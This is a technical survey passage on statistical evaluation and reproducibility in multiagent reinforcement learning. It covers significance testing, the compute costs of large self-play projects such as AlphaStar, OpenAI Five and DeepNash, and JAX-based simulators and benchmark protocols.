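A more basic objection is that an average over unlike tasks has no clear meaning. Mathieu and colleagues point out that a method may win on most games only because it wins on the easy ones. They know of no proper statistical guarantee for such comparisons, treat the question as open, and restrict their own test to one task at a time. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Agarwal and colleagues re-examined a set of well-known Atari algorithms and found that ranking by median gave a different order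 from ranking by IQM. They also call the best choice of measure an open question.

Researchers must also choose how to rescale returns. The protocol of Gorsane and colleagues sets the lowest return among the compared algorithms on each task to 0 and the highest to 1. If three methods score 97, 98 and 99 on an easy map, their rescaled scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, so this trivial difference counts as much as a decisive one on a hard map. Adding a very weak baseline would push all three scores close to 1.

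The usual bootstrap interval also treats the tasks as fixed, so it estimates how much results would vary across new runs on the same maps, not across different maps. Agarwal and colleagues got much wider intervals when they resampled the Atari games as well as the runs. A narrow interval over six chosen maps can therefore still reflect a favourable choice of maps.

None of these statistics accounts for tuning. An interval computed from runs with one configuration leaves out the variation between configurations, which could exceed the variation between algorithms in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues say that their tools apply after tuning is finished. They mention a proposal by Jordan and colleagues to evaluate only complete algorithms that need no tuning, with a recommended 1,000 to 10,000 runs per task. That many runs would be infeasible on SMAC. Mathieu and colleagues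 instead build on a workflow by Patterson and colleagues, which uses three runs per configuration to choose the settings and a separate set of runs for the comparison.

Researchers also disagree about whether to test for significance. Agarwal and colleagues advise against it, because people often read a non-significant result as proof of no difference, and because even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs. In their data, one algorithm's lead over another was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became so with more. They recommend reporting the size of the difference with its confidence interval. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test with a significance level below 5%. The two positions are close in practice, because checking whether the difference's confidence interval excludes zero amounts to a significance test.

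Comparing methods on several maps requires accounting for multiple comparisons. If two identical methods are compared on 14 maps with an independent 5% test on each, the chance of at least one false difference is 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.36% per map, which reduces power. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends either this correction or control of the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of reported differences that are false and usually reduces power less.

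### Adding runs until the answer is clear

A fixed number of runs wastes computation when two methods differ greatly and is too small when they perform similarly. Researchers could instead add runs until a difference becomes significant, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false positive. With normally distributed scores, testing at the 5% level after each of five batches of runs finds a difference between equally good methods about 14% of the time.

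AdaStop, a procedure by Mathieu and colleagues, lets researchers test for a difference repeatedly as they add runs, by dividing the permitted error rate among the tests. For example, researchers train each method five times and test. If the result is unclear, they add five runs per method and test again, up to a maximum set beforehand. A further correction covers comparisons among more than two methods.

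Each look uses a permutation test, which does not assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. The test pools the scores of both methods, divides them into two groups in every possible way (or in a large random sample of ways), and counts how often the gap between the groups is at least as large as the observed gap. Suppose each run either succeeds or fails, and A succeeds in all five runs and B in two. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten scores, 42 give a gap of at least 60 points in either direction, so the p-value is 17%. With five such runs per method, only a gap of 80 points or more would be significant at the usual 5% level.

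Colas and colleagues warned in 2019 against using permutation tests with fewer than ten runs because of false positives, but their program may have caused some of those false positives. With three runs in each group, the six scores can be divided in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 10%, and a correct test can never find a difference at the 5% level. Their test found one in 12% of simulated comparisons of this size.

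AdaStop's guarantee is exact for testing whether two methods have the same distribution of scores. For a difference in means, it holds only in the limit of many runs, and Mathieu and colleagues advise allowing for at least 30 runs per method in case the early tests are inconclusive.

The savings depend on how far apart the methods are. In tests with a maximum of 30 runs, five runs each were enough to separate the single-agent method SAC from PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot. On Hopper, another simulated robot, separating SAC from DDPG and TRPO took ten runs each, and SAC and PPO could not be separated even after 30. Mathieu and colleagues describe SAC and PPO as performing equally on Hopper, but 30 runs would often miss a gap of half a standard deviation. In the 2019 simulations, Welch's test detected a gap of that size only 48% of the time.

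## What large self-play and population runs cost, and who can repeat them

Mathieu and colleagues advise allowing for at least 30 runs per method, but the most famous results in multiagent learning usually come from a single run. These runs use self-play or population training, and can occupy hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks or months.

### Why these runs need so much computation

In self-play, agents produce their own training data by playing, which can take far more computation than learning from that data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searches through many possible continuations before each move and runs its network throughout the search. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt AlphaZero for Go, using 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to play games and only 8 to train the network. The program made 1,600 search steps per move, so at 150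 moves per game its 20 million games needed up to 4.8 trillion network evaluations.

The agents also need suitable opponents. An agent in plain self-play can cycle through strategies and forget how to beat older ones, so training programs store old copies of the agent and keep using them as opponents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, which learned the five-against-five video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its current policy and 20% against earlier ones.

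DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the full game of StarCraft II, in a league of 12 agents, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, learned to beat the whole league. Three main exploiters played only the current main agents, looking for their weaknesses, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. All 12 agents had the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of it was used to train opponents for the three main agents that DeepMind finally tested.

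The number of possible pairings grows with the square of the population size. A population of $n$ agents has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 435 for 30 agents and 393,828 for 888. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analyses a table of results among 888 agents from AlphaStar's final league. A StarCraft II game lasts about ten minutes, so playing each of those pairs once would take 7.5 years of game time. Estimating each win rate to within ten points would take about 100 games per pair.

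Team games increase the number of possible matches further. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents to play capture the flag, two against two. Thirty agents can form 82,215 different matches. The researchers avoided playing them all by assuming that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. They also favoured matches between agents of similar skill. The program was about 18 times as likely to match an agent with one it beat half the time as with one it beat 90% of the time.

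Each agent's best strategy also changes as the others learn, and old games quickly become less useful for training. Berner and colleagues measured this in small training runs of about a week. Learning slowed significantly when the data came from a policy about eight versions old, a lag of only a few minutes. Using each piece of data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning. The program therefore has to keep generating new games.

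After all this computation, the whole population provides only one observation of how well the training method works. In capture the flag, a losing agent copied the network weights, rewards and hyperparameters of a better one, then randomly changed some of the rewards and settings. The 30 agents also learned from playing one another, so their final scores are related. If the scores of two agents from the same population have correlation $\rho$ across repeated runs, then $n$ agents are worth only

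$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 30 agents, this is 1.9 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 1.1 at $\rho = 0.9$. Estimating $\rho$ would itself require training the whole population several times. A standard deviation across the 30 agents describes the spread within one run and gives no idea of how a second run would end.

### The scale of four well-known projects

Jaderberg and colleagues ran 1,920 games in parallel and trained their agents for two billion steps, which they equate to about 450,000 five-minute games, or more than four years of play. That figure appears to be per agent. If so, the population of 30 agents played about 3.4 million games, with four players in each.

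OpenAI Five used 770 ± 50 PFlops/s·days of computation. One PFlops/s·day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day. At its peak, the system used 1,536 GPUs for the network updates, in addition to the machines that played the games. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions.

AlphaStar's training figures depend on the version. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) introduced the program in January 2019. The news site bit-tech quoted DeepMind's figures for that version: 14 days of training, with 16 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) per agent. In October 2019, DeepMind called it a "preliminary version". The league in the published paper trained for 44 days with 32 TPUs per agent and produced almost 900 different players. This comes to 1,408 TPU-days per agent, against 224 in January, so anyone who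 planned to repeat the published run from the January figures would have less than a sixth of the computation needed per agent.

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimated that repeating the final league would cost an independent researcher $3.24 million in TPU rental, excluding tuning and evaluation. At that price, the five runs common in SMAC papers would cost $16.2 million.

DeepNash, also from DeepMind, plays Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the final agent on 1,024 TPU nodes, 768 for learning and 256 for playing. They report 7.21 million updates, each on a batch of 768 games. If training used each game once, DeepNash played about 5.5 billion games.

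| System | Computation | Length of training | Full runs described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag agents | 30 agents, 1,920 parallel games | 2 billion steps | One on indoor maps, one on outdoor maps |
| OpenAI Five | 770 PFlops/s·days | 180 days over ten months | One, and a later run with the final settings |
| AlphaStar, final version | 12 agents with 32 TPUs each | 44 days | One league |
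| DeepNash | 1,024 TPU nodes | 7.21 million updates | One final agent |

Smaller projects also have trouble repeating long runs. *AlphaZe∗∗*, which adapts AlphaZero to games with hidden information, trained a model for 16 days on Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego, and ran those experiments only once because of the cost. On DarkHex, where training took about 26 hours, it used three seeds.

### What a single run leaves open

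With one run, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the seed. AlphaStar's three main agents, one for each race, were rated 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg on the game's official matchmaking system. The method may suit Protoss better, or the Protoss agent may have found a good strategy by luck. Training a second league with a new seed could help distinguish these explanations.

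It is also hard to tell which ingredients a system needs. Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar's components only in a simplified setting, with one map, one race and much less training. They compared agents by Elo rating, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. Training with main agents alone gave a rating of 1,540, and adding both kinds of exploiter raised it to 1,824. An agent trained without human game records reached only 149, a gap too large to be likely to come from the seed. But plain self-play scored 1,519, only 21 points below the mixture of opponents that AlphaStar's main agents used. That corresponds to winning 53% of games, a difference that a new seed could easily reverse. Plain self-play had a clearer weakness in that its agents lost more often to their own past versions.

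Even the clear results might change at full scale, where training is longer and the agents encounter every race and map. Checking them at that scale would require training another league for each component removed.

It is also unclear whether DeepNash needed its learning algorithm, R-NaD, to master Stratego. Rudolph and colleagues later found that PPO and similar generic methods did at least as well as R-NaD in five much smaller games of hidden information. Finding out whether PPO would have mastered Stratego might take a run about as large as the original.

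DeepNash's results against people also depend on expert testing and on rules that correct the trained policy during play, as well as on training. A former Stratego world champion examined successive versions for weaknesses, and the researchers used the findings to improve the agent. One rule removes moves with a probability below 3%, and another removes moves that a short look ahead identifies as mistakes. With these rules, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches (84%) on an online platform where strong players compete. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%. Detecting a ten-point drop in win rate from removing one of the rules would take about 260 matches with each version.

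A group with enough hardware would still have trouble working from the papers alone. R-NaD keeps the agent close to a reference policy, which it replaces at intervals. Perolat and colleagues list intervals of 10,000 updates for the first 100 or so replacements, 100,000 for the next 65, and 35,000 after that. The third phase would begin after about 7.5 million updates, but the listed maximum is 7.21 million. The capture-the-flag preprint has a similar problem. Under its rule, an agent copies a better one if its estimated chance of beating that agent is below 70%. Taken literally, the rule also applies to agents that win most of their games against the one they would copy.

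### OpenAI Five's second run

Berner and colleagues changed OpenAI Five repeatedly during training. They altered the rewards, the inputs and the network, let the agents control more of the game's mechanics, and followed updates to Dota 2. Only eight days before the match against the world champions, they switched to the version of the game used in it.

To avoid restarting training each time, the researchers used a method they call surgery, which converts the old network into one that fits the new program but plays as before. When the game description gains a new input, for example, the weights attached to it can start at zero, so the network ignores the input until training changes those weights. The researchers performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months, along with many unsuccessful attempts, and nobody could repeat that history step by step.

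OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final code and environment. Rerun used 150 ± 5 PFlops/s·days, about a fifth of the original computation, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. This is good evidence that the changes made to the code and environment during the original training were unnecessary for reaching that level of skill. The original agent's skill also levelled off below Rerun's, so continuing from an old network may have limited it.

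But Rerun is not a repeat of the first experiment. The same team trained it with the same code, using settings found through ten months of trial and error on the first agent, so its cost excludes the cost of finding those settings. The two runs also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much results vary between seeds.

The paper also gives inconsistent durations for Rerun. It dates the run from 18 May to 12 June 2019, less than four weeks, but also says that it took two months. Berner and colleagues use the two-month figure to estimate that restarting after each of twenty surgeries would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40. Using their dates instead gives about 16 months.

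Their smaller experiments show why researchers do not use less hardware and wait longer. Rerun's batches were eight times as large as the baseline's, which made learning about 2.5 times as fast early in training. The larger batches therefore used roughly three times the computation to reach the same skill. With the smaller batch, Berner and colleagues would have expected Rerun to take five months instead of two, and probably longer.

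### Rebuilding AlphaZero for Go

The most thorough attempts to reproduce a large self-play result have been in Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the AlphaZero preprint, reported that AlphaZero won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. Two equally strong programs would produce a result at least this uneven about 6% of the time. Outsiders could not play more games to check because DeepMind had released neither the code nor the trained networks.

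Tian and colleagues had to fill gaps in the published description. DeepMind had not specified AlphaZero's replay buffer size, so the team used AlphaGo Zero's 500,000 games. They chose their own values for two constants that control the search. The papers also left unclear whether the training targets should become less random after the first 30 moves, as move selection does during self-play.

During training, the network also overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too early and the stored games became less varied. The program corrected this by sampling equal numbers of Black and White wins.

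The ELF OpenGo run took 16 days and reached superhuman strength after nine. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to play and 64 to train, but ELF OpenGo ran on different chips, so the two costs are hard to compare. Tian and colleagues describe their network as "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of the same size. They could not settle the question with a direct match because they had no copy of AlphaZero to play against.

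ELF OpenGo's best-known result is its 20–0 record against four of the world's top 30 professionals, but an earlier prototype played those games. The researchers could not reproduce the prototype because they had changed the code while training it. They found that the final network was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. They released both networks, so others can check this comparison.

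Tian and colleagues also found that the network's strength varied a great deal during training, even after they lowered the learning rate. Self-play Elo, the usual measure of progress, compares each version only with the one before, so it can keep rising while the network gets worse against older versions. When they rated the sampled versions using matches among all of them, they found a loss of skill between 300,000 and 400,000 updates that had not shown up in self-play Elo. After comparing versions directly, they chose the one from 1.29 million updates as their final network, although the run continued to 1.5 million.

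Other groups reached similar results with different resources. Volunteers donated GPU time to train Leela Zero (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020). Leela Zero is only a partly independent reproduction, because it sometimes trained on data from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks. Tian and colleagues put Minigo, another open-source program, at about the same level as Leela Zero. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) uses Minigo on a 9×9 board, instead of the full 19×19, to compare the speed of computer systems. The benchmark measures how often the network predicts the moves in human reference games, so a good score is weak evidence of strength in full-size Go.

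KataGo, the most efficient of these programs, kept AlphaZero's general approach but changed many details. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) estimates that KataGo learned about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, measured by network evaluations during self-play. KataGo won 246 and 254 games in two 400-game matches against ELF's final network. Several groups succeeded with different code and hardware, so AlphaZero's central idea very likely works, but their results do not confirm the original training time or exact settings.

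### Smaller copies of AlphaStar

Attempts to repeat AlphaStar have been less complete. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source system that plays only Zerg. Its developers had orders of magnitude less compute than AlphaStar used, and a faithful reimplementation of AlphaStar's methods failed at that scale. They reached competitive play only after adding their own techniques, including new types of league agent and hand-written rules that guide the policy's exploration.

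Such a failure may mean that the original method needs more computation, or that the reimplementation lacks a detail the AlphaStar paper leaves out. The TStarBot-X developers favour the first explanation, but only a run at the original scale could confirm it. Their experience also weakens the case for testing components in small experiments, since a component that is unnecessary at one scale may be essential at another.

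Researchers can resolve such doubts more easily for small systems. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) tested the algorithms in OpenSpiel, a public library of games and learning methods. Most matched or beat the best published performance, some only after extensive searches for better settings. Several still fell short, but other researchers could continue the search because each run took little compute.

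### What one large run can establish

One successful run is enough to show that something is possible, even if later attempts fail. When OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0, it showed that a self-play system could reach that level, at least with the 17 heroes it supported out of 117. It also won 99.4% of 7,257 games in a public event, and 99.0% when the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned are excluded. Small experiments could not have provided this evidence, because agents at that level did not exist until someone paid for the run.

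One successful run is weak evidence of how often a method succeeds, because it puts the 95% lower bound on the success rate at only 5%. The true rate could be far higher, and the steady progress of the large projects suggests that it is. But researchers also restart and revert training when it goes badly, as Berner and colleagues did, so a published run may be the one that worked out of several attempts.

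Berner and colleagues hypothesize that their methods could solve any continuous two-team, zero-sum environment that researchers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Researchers would need runs on other games to test this, and several runs with and without a particular ingredient to learn whether it matters. Repeated runs are becoming practical for some games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) reached superhuman play in a real-time strategy game in seven days on four GPUs. Ten repeats would take 280 GPU-days, less than 1% of the GPU time ELF OpenGo used for one run.

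## Faster simulators and cheaper experiments

Repeated runs take a long time even for an ordinary study on SMAC. Hu and colleagues collected 10 million environment steps in 9 hours, or about 310 steps per second, on one desktop computer with a Core i7-7820X processor and a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

Suppose a researcher compares four methods on SMAC's 14 maps, with ten runs each. That makes 4 × 14 × 10 = 560 runs. At 2 million steps per run, the study takes

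$$\frac{560 \times 2\ \text{million}}{10\ \text{million}} \times 9\ \text{hours} = 1{,}008\ \text{hours}$$

or 42 days without a break. At 20 million steps per run it takes 420 days.

The calculation assumes that time grows in proportion to the number of steps and that every map and method runs at the same speed, but large battles run more slowly. Hu and colleagues also reached their speed by playing eight games in parallel, which lowers QMIX's final score somewhat. The total also leaves out tuning. Trying 50 configurations of each method on one map, with three seeds each, adds 600 runs and another 1,080 hours.

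### Moving the game onto the graphics card

Each copy of SMAC runs the full StarCraft II game, which needs far more memory and computation than a small battle requires. The game runs on the CPU, and university computers often have few CPU cores. The agents' networks usually run on the GPU, so the program must keep copying observations to the GPU and actions back to the CPU.

JAX, a Python library, compiles numerical code to run on graphics cards and similar chips. A researcher writes the rules of a game as a function that takes the current state and the agents' actions and returns the next state. JAX can then apply this function to thousands of games at once. The games and the networks run on the same card, so the program doesn't have to copy data between the main processor and the card at each step. JAX can also run many copies of a whole training program at once, so one card can train with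 many random seeds in parallel.

In *JaxMARL*, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) rewrote several multiagent benchmarks this way. The table gives the environment steps per second they measured with agents that act at random, on an A100 graphics card and a 64-core processor. The StarCraft rows compare SMAC with SMAX, the team's simplified version of it.

| Environment | Original, one copy | JAX, one copy | JAX, 10,000 copies |
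|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (particle game) | 83,000 | 5,500 | 40 million |
| Hanabi | 2,100 | 1,400 | 5 million |
| Overcooked | 1,900 | 3,600 | 17 million |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 83 | 540 | 2.7 million |
| StarCraft, 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 150 | 190,000 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from running many copies at once. A single copy of Spread runs 15 times slower in JAX than in the original program. The last column overstates JAX's advantage because the original programs ran only one copy each. If each of the 64 cores had run 2s3z at full speed, SMAC would have reached about 5,300 steps per second, and SMAX would still have been 500 times faster.

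Training speeds up much less than simulation, because the networks must still choose actions and learn. On an RTX 4090 card, Rutherford and colleagues trained IPPO up to 31 times as fast on SMAX as an older library did on SMAC. Their widely quoted 12,500-fold speedup comes from training many IPPO runs at once on Spread. They also finished 1,024 QMIX runs on the particle games in 198 seconds, while the older library took 70 minutes for one.

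A run of 10 million steps on SMAX took 10 minutes on average with PPO and 60 minutes with Q-learning methods such as QMIX. Running two methods of each kind ten times on each of nine SMAX scenarios would therefore take about 210 hours. The same 360 runs on SMAC would take 3,240 hours at the speed of Hu and colleagues' runs.

Q-learning gains less from fast simulators because its networks need a certain number of updates for each batch of new games. When thousands of games run at once, new data arrive faster than the networks can use them, so Rutherford and colleagues ran fewer games in parallel for these methods. The replay buffer also fills the graphics card's memory, which is why they left Hanabi and the largest SMAX battles out of their comparison of PPO with Q-learning. Fast simulators may therefore push researchers towards PPO for practical reasons, regardless of which method learns more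 from the same number of steps.

### Superhuman play on a small budget

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players spread armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base, seeing only the cells near their own territory. Straka and colleagues rewrote the game in JAX. The earlier simulator reached 8,800 frames (game turns) per second on a 64-thread processor. The new one reached 684,000 on the same processor and 42.8 million on one H200 graphics card running 262,144 games.

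Their agent learned by PPO in self-play against only its current policy, with a reward only for winning or losing. Training started with the two bases close together, so that the untrained policy would sometimes win by chance, and then moved them apart. Training took seven days on four H200 GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. The agent then played on the public ladder for two months, came first in all ten weekly standings, and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. It beat the player whom the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67.

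The simulator was no longer the bottleneck. One training iteration processed 262,144 frames per card and took about 9 seconds, of which the simulator needed at most about a tenth of a second. Most of the rest went into running and updating the network. Straka and colleagues therefore cut the learning time by updating the network only on the quarter of moves with the largest advantages in absolute value. Without this filter, an iteration took about 20 seconds.

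They borrowed the filter from a project on Stratego, the board game that DeepNash plays. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues announced a far stronger player that cost a few thousand dollars to train in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025). They described the system, called Ataraxos, more fully in *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information* (2026).

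One network arranges the 40 pieces and another moves them, and both learn by self-play. Sokota and colleagues reward randomness and limit the size of each update to reduce the cycling that occurs in plain self-play, as do the generic methods that Rudolph and colleagues tested. They start with a strong reward for randomness and large updates, then lower both during training.

A third network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move in a real game, the program samples possible layouts from this network, plays out the candidate moves for a few turns and averages the predicted results. It uses these averages to improve its policy for that one decision, then picks a move.

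| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes, two to three months | 16 H100 cards for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Games against people online | 42 wins in 50 | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against one champion |
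| Games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Sokota and colleagues estimate that training Ataraxos cost about 1/500 as much as training DeepNash. The DeepNash figure relies on one developer's memory of how long training took. Ataraxos played about a thirtieth as many games, so each game was also roughly 17 times cheaper. A fast simulator, written directly for graphics cards, explains only part of the saving, because it does not reduce the number of games the agents need.

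Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match and learned that DeepNash's code no longer works. The online results are hard to compare because the programs faced different opponents. Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, who had 20 games to look for weaknesses. Sokota and colleagues argue that DeepNash's online opponents were far below the top level, because most players had left the website it played on by 2022. Niemeijer also beat DeepNash at the 2023 championship, which supports the researchers' view that Ataraxos is much stronger.

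The $8,000 covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led to its settings. Still, ten repeats of that run would cost less than $80,000, compared with at least $30 million for ten runs of DeepNash. A university group could afford to measure how much the result depends on the random seed.

### A rewritten benchmark is a different benchmark

SMAX, by Rutherford and colleagues, recreates SMAC's battles without the StarCraft II engine and with simpler rules. It treats units as discs on a plane, leaves out shields and health regeneration, and omits three unit types, including the healer and the exploding baneling. Its scenario list includes eight of SMAC's original 14 maps. Corridor, MMM2 and bane_vs_bane are among the six missing maps, although results on these three have shaped many comparisons between methods.

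SMAC and SMAX also differ in their rewards and opponents. SMAC's reward for damage grows with the number of agents, so on 27m_vs_30m a team that acts at random gets about 10 of the 20 available points. SMAX always gives half of the reward for damage and half for winning. SMAC's scripted enemy walks to a fixed place and attacks whatever it meets, while the SMAX enemy searches for the team.

Rutherford and colleagues found that 10m_vs_11m is much harder in SMAX than in SMAC, and 3s_vs_5z much easier. Win rates in the two therefore aren't comparable, even though the maps have the same names. Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) add in *MARL-BattleGrounds* that SMAX's units only move and shoot, so it rewards a narrow set of skills. Their JAX game has five classes with different abilities, such as healing and stunning.

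Researchers can copy simpler games exactly and check the copy. Rutherford and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded Hanabi games in their version and got the same states and scores as the original program. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked Generals.io games, and the simulated board matched the one in the game's own engine after every turn. Earlier Hanabi results therefore remain comparable as far as the game's rules are concerned.

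### More parallel games need different settings

Running more games at once gives PPO more data for each round of updates, so settings that worked with eight games may not work with thousands. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) recommends keeping the learning rate and mini-batch size fixed and increasing the number of mini-batches, which means more updates per round. Yu and colleagues found that too many updates per round harmed MAPPO on SMAC, so researchers should test this recommendation before relying on it with several agents.

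For IPPO on SMAX, Rutherford and colleagues played 64 games at once and used a learning rate of 0.004, eight times the rate Yu and colleagues used for MAPPO on corridor. The games and networks also differ, so parallelism explains only part of the difference. But a researcher who reused Yu and colleagues' rate on SMAX could easily end up with a weak baseline.

Parallel games can also produce unbalanced data. Massively parallel PPO usually advances all games together by a small number of steps and then updates the networks. If 1,000-step games all start together and advance 20 steps per round, the first batch contains only openings and the fiftieth only endings. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes starting the games at different times. The Stratego simulator restarts each game as soon as it ends, so its games reach different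 stages without deliberate staggering. How games are started and restarted hardly matters when each batch contains whole games, and a paper could easily omit it.

Memory limits can also make a comparison unequal. In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared IPPO, MAPPO and a Q-learning method in a survival game where three agents with different skills trade resources. They copied the PPO settings from the single-agent version of the game, but ran fewer parallel games for MAPPO so that it would fit in GPU memory. MAPPO learned fastest at first but finished slightly behind the other two. They see the success of independent learning in some of their settings as a sign that methods like MAPPO are overfitted to a few popular benchmarks. The copied settings and the smaller number of parallel games are equally plausible explanations.

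### Where the saved computation goes

Researchers can use a faster simulator for more runs, longer runs or harder games. Al Omari and colleagues chose longer runs. In their three-agent game, 250 million steps of IPPO take 52 minutes on one graphics card. They trained every method for a billion steps, which takes about three and a half hours, but used only three seeds. Ten seeds for each of the three methods would have taken a little over four days at that speed.

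Longer training can also reverse a result. Hawili and colleagues trained IPPO at about a million game steps per minute. After 40 million steps, roughly 40 minutes, it lost to all three of their scripted opponents. After 250 million steps, it won 579 of 600 games against them.

Run counts in other papers with fast simulators vary as much as they did before. Rutherford and colleagues used ten seeds, as did *Jaxolotl* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must follow many different instructions. *PowerZooJax* (2026), on power grids, used five. *JAXtari* (2026), a set of Atari-style games for one agent, used three. Its main learning curves took 180 GPU-hours, so ten seeds would have taken about 600, more than the estimated 500 hours for the entire project. These papers are too few to establish a trend, but they show that faster simulators alone have not led researchers to a standard number of runs.

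*CRAX* (2026), a single-agent benchmark for safe behaviour, used its fast simulator to train 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With three seeds, the confidence intervals overlapped for most of training, so the ranking of the methods was unclear. The average interval more than halved between two and three seeds and nearly halved again between three and five. The paper concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. That may be true for large differences between methods, but with ten seeds the interval on the hardest tasks was still about six times as wide as on the easiest.

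The Generals.io experiments use cheap computation in both ways. To test the filter that drops three quarters of the moves, Straka and colleagues trained five seeds with it and five without it, each for 24 hours on one GPU. The table gives the final Elo ratings.

| Seed | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 2,105 | 1,669 | 1,934 | 2,133 | 2,114 | 1,991 |
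| Without it | 1,721 | 1,796 | 1,731 | 1,749 | 1,744 | 1,748 |

With only seed 45, the filter would have appeared to lower the score, and with only seed 44, it would have appeared to raise it by 384 points. Even with five seeds, the difference at this setting was not significant (p = 0.08), but it was significant when all the filter settings tried were pooled.

They also compared three schedules for lowering the learning rate and the reward for randomness during training, running each once at full scale. Playing strength was similar across the three, and they suspect that the exact shape of the schedule matters little, but they acknowledge that their evidence covers only these schedules. The runs took 2,016 GPU-hours, enough for 84 of the smaller runs.

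## Proposed guidelines and whether papers follow them

Faster simulators let researchers train more teams, but researchers still have to agree on how many runs to make, how to score them and what to publish. They have proposed guidelines for this since at least 2018, but published papers only partly follow them.

### Early advice

In their 2018 survey, Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor asked multiagent researchers to report the computation they used, but did not specify exactly what to count. An algorithm that needs few environment steps may still need many processor hours, and running a slow game can take more computation than the learning does.

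They also asked researchers to report negative results from carefully designed experiments. They acknowledged that researchers have little reason to do so, because a negative result lowers a paper's chance of acceptance.

Their third request was to show a new idea in the simplest setting that exposes it before moving to a complex one. The QMIX paper uses a two-step game before StarCraft. The LOLA paper, which introduces agents that anticipate how their opponents will learn, begins with a game of two players and two actions. Other groups can repeat such experiments with little compute. But a small game cannot show whether the idea or the optimiser produced a high score on a large benchmark, so researchers also need ablations, in which they remove or change one part of the full method and train again. Of the 75 papers that Gorsane and colleagues reviewed, 33 included an ablation, and the share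 rose over time.

### The 2022 protocol

Gorsane and colleagues turned general advice like this into default numbers for cooperative tasks. The last column of the table shows how many of the 75 papers already followed each recommendation in their protocol.

| Item | Default | Problem it addresses | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training length | 2 million steps off-policy, 20 million on-policy | Scores from runs of different lengths | 2 |
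| Training runs | 10 per method and task | Luck with random seeds | Not counted |
| Evaluation episodes | 32 at each evaluation | Unreported or very noisy win rates | 4 |
| Evaluation interval | Every 10,000 steps | Learning curves that readers cannot compare | 4 |
| Final score | Best policy found in training, replayed for 320 new episodes | Scores that come from one lucky evaluation | 2 |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals | Averages with no sign of their reliability | 16 |
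| Combining tasks | Returns rescaled to between 0 and 1, then pooled | Tasks with different reward scales, and selective reading of single maps | 8 |
| Publication | Code and raw data | Unreported implementation details | 36 |

The uncertainty count includes papers that used 95% intervals, the task-combination count includes papers that pooled results across maps or environments, and the publication count includes papers with a public code repository.

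The evaluation defaults were the most common values in the literature, but each appeared in only four papers because most papers didn't report these settings. Like Papoudakis and colleagues, Gorsane and colleagues gave on-policy methods ten times as many training steps as off-policy methods. They kept the off-policy default at 2 million steps so that groups with little hardware could follow the protocol on SMAC, although newer papers trained for longer.

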